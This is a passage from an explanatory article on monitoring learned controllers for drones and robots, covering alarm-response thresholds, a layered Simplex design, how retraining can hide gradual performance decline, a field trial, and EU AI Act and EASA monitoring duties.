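| Land | 900 | 100 | −17 | 400 |

With these figures, slowing down is worthwhile once P exceeds about 3%, and landing is better above about 13%. The same monitor can therefore justify slowing down at the first alarm and landing if the alarm persists.

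P must be the probability of the outcome the response is meant to prevent. After an alarm about the dynamics, there may be a 90% chance that they have changed but only a 20% chance that they have changed in a harmful way. If the purpose of landing is to avoid a crash, P should be 20%.

### A layered design for the drone

The drone in the opening section acts 50 times a second. At every step, Simplex switching logic can check whether the fallback could still bring the drone to a safe hover.

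Two fast monitors also run at every step. One scores how unusual the observation is, and the other adds up the errors of a transition model that receives the commanded thrust. An alarm from either halves the speed limit for ten seconds, moves the drone away from obstacles, and makes the switching logic assume weaker motors. If each monitor gives a false alarm every 45 minutes on average, the drone gets one about every 22 minutes. Responding to these for ten seconds each takes up less than 1% of its flying time. Landing at every false alarm would cut short more than half of all 20-minute flights.

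If the dynamics alarm persists, the drone does a short hover test away from people. The command it needs to hover shows how much thrust the motors have lost, and the operator can then calculate which gusts the drone can no longer resist.

After each flight, a slower test adds the outcome, judged by the operator's current standard, to the record. It may need dozens of flights to detect a moderate decline, so it can't protect the drone in the air. It helps the operator decide whether to keep the drone in service and whether the controller needs retraining.

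| Event | Fast alarm | Outcome test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch by hand at a steep tilt | Unfamiliar input | No decline | Keep flying |
| Replacement propellers | Changed dynamics | No decline | Update the transition model |
| 40% loss of thrust | Changed dynamics | No decline in still air | Ground and repair |
| Client now wants a level camera | None | Decline by the new standard | Retrain with a new reward |

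In the first two rows, the outcome tests show that the operator can lift the extra caution. In the third, the operator grounds the drone before any flight has gone badly, because the hover test has shown that too little thrust is left to handle gusts. Retraining would be the wrong response, since no controller can restore the lost thrust. In the last row, the fast monitors can't help.

### How retraining can hide a slow decline

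After retraining, the old reference data no longer describe the controller. Its usual rewards and internal features may have changed, and it may visit different states. Engineers therefore have to record new flights and reset the monitors' thresholds. If they also take the new performance as the standard, later comparisons will leave out any decline that happened before the reset.

Suppose a drone succeeds in 95% of flights and the operator tolerates a fall of 3 percentage points. Wear lowers the success rate by 2 points every three months, even after engineers retrain the controller for the worn hardware. Each time, they adopt the new success rate as the reference. The monitor never measures a fall of more than 2 points, but after five rounds the drone succeeds in only 85% of flights. In general, n resets of the reference can hide a total loss of up to n times the tolerance.

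Engineers can solve this by separating the two uses of reference data. Recent flights can show how much the scores normally vary, while the required level of performance should stay fixed unless somebody deliberately changes it. Repeating a fixed set of test flights after every retraining would reveal the fall from 95% to 85%. Engineers should also keep the original transition model, because a new one trained on recent flights will treat the weakened motor as normal. The difference between the two models' predictions shows how far the drone has changed.

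If the fallback takes over whenever a flight becomes difficult, the logs will contain few examples of the learned controller in those situations. Retraining on these logs alone could leave the controller weakest in the situations where it most needs to improve.

### A field trial with a learned controller

Jäger and colleagues also tested their delivery robot on an urban test track with a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. They ran it with the Simplex system, using a 0.6-second lookahead. The robot's largest deviations from its path in three runs were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 m. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there.

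The trial shows that the whole system can run on a real robot without constantly interrupting the learned controller. It is weak evidence about safety after a change, because there were only three runs and Jäger and colleagues didn't deliberately alter the robot or the ground. They also report no runs without the fallback, so it isn't clear whether the takeovers prevented anything worse than a wide turn.

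Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16, has been in operational use since 2014. It shows that automatic takeover can work outside the laboratory, but it protects against ground collisions and doesn't measure whether the pilot has become less competent.

### Monitoring duties in European law

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" and to use the data to evaluate whether the systems still comply with the Act. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose".

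This definition is much closer to expected return than to input novelty, so logging only unfamiliar inputs would probably not be enough. The intended purpose also includes the context and conditions of use, so providers need some information about those too. Article 72 doesn't specify a tolerance, a false-alarm rate or a maximum detection delay.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The regulation did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists as applicable since 2 August 2026 for one group of Annex I products.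 The duty probably has limited practical effect for now, because the requirements that providers would have to check against don't apply yet.

The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

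Retraining can also have legal consequences. It counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. A provider that expects to retrain a controller therefore has good reason to describe the procedure in the original assessment.

Many robots and drones will come under separate rules for their sector. For machinery, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements that reflect Article 72, to apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it requires only that future rules take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include Article 72. The monitoring duties for a learned flight controller will therefore depend mainly on aviation law.

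That law is still in preparation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will follow later. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA already discusses reinforcement learning in a separate draft concept paper, but that paper is guidance.

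In a paper on its general approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and includes performance monitoring in this work. EASA's definition of this domain, which Dario and colleagues quote, mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. A drone with a weak motor can satisfy all of these restrictions, so checking them is no substitute for monitoring its performance.
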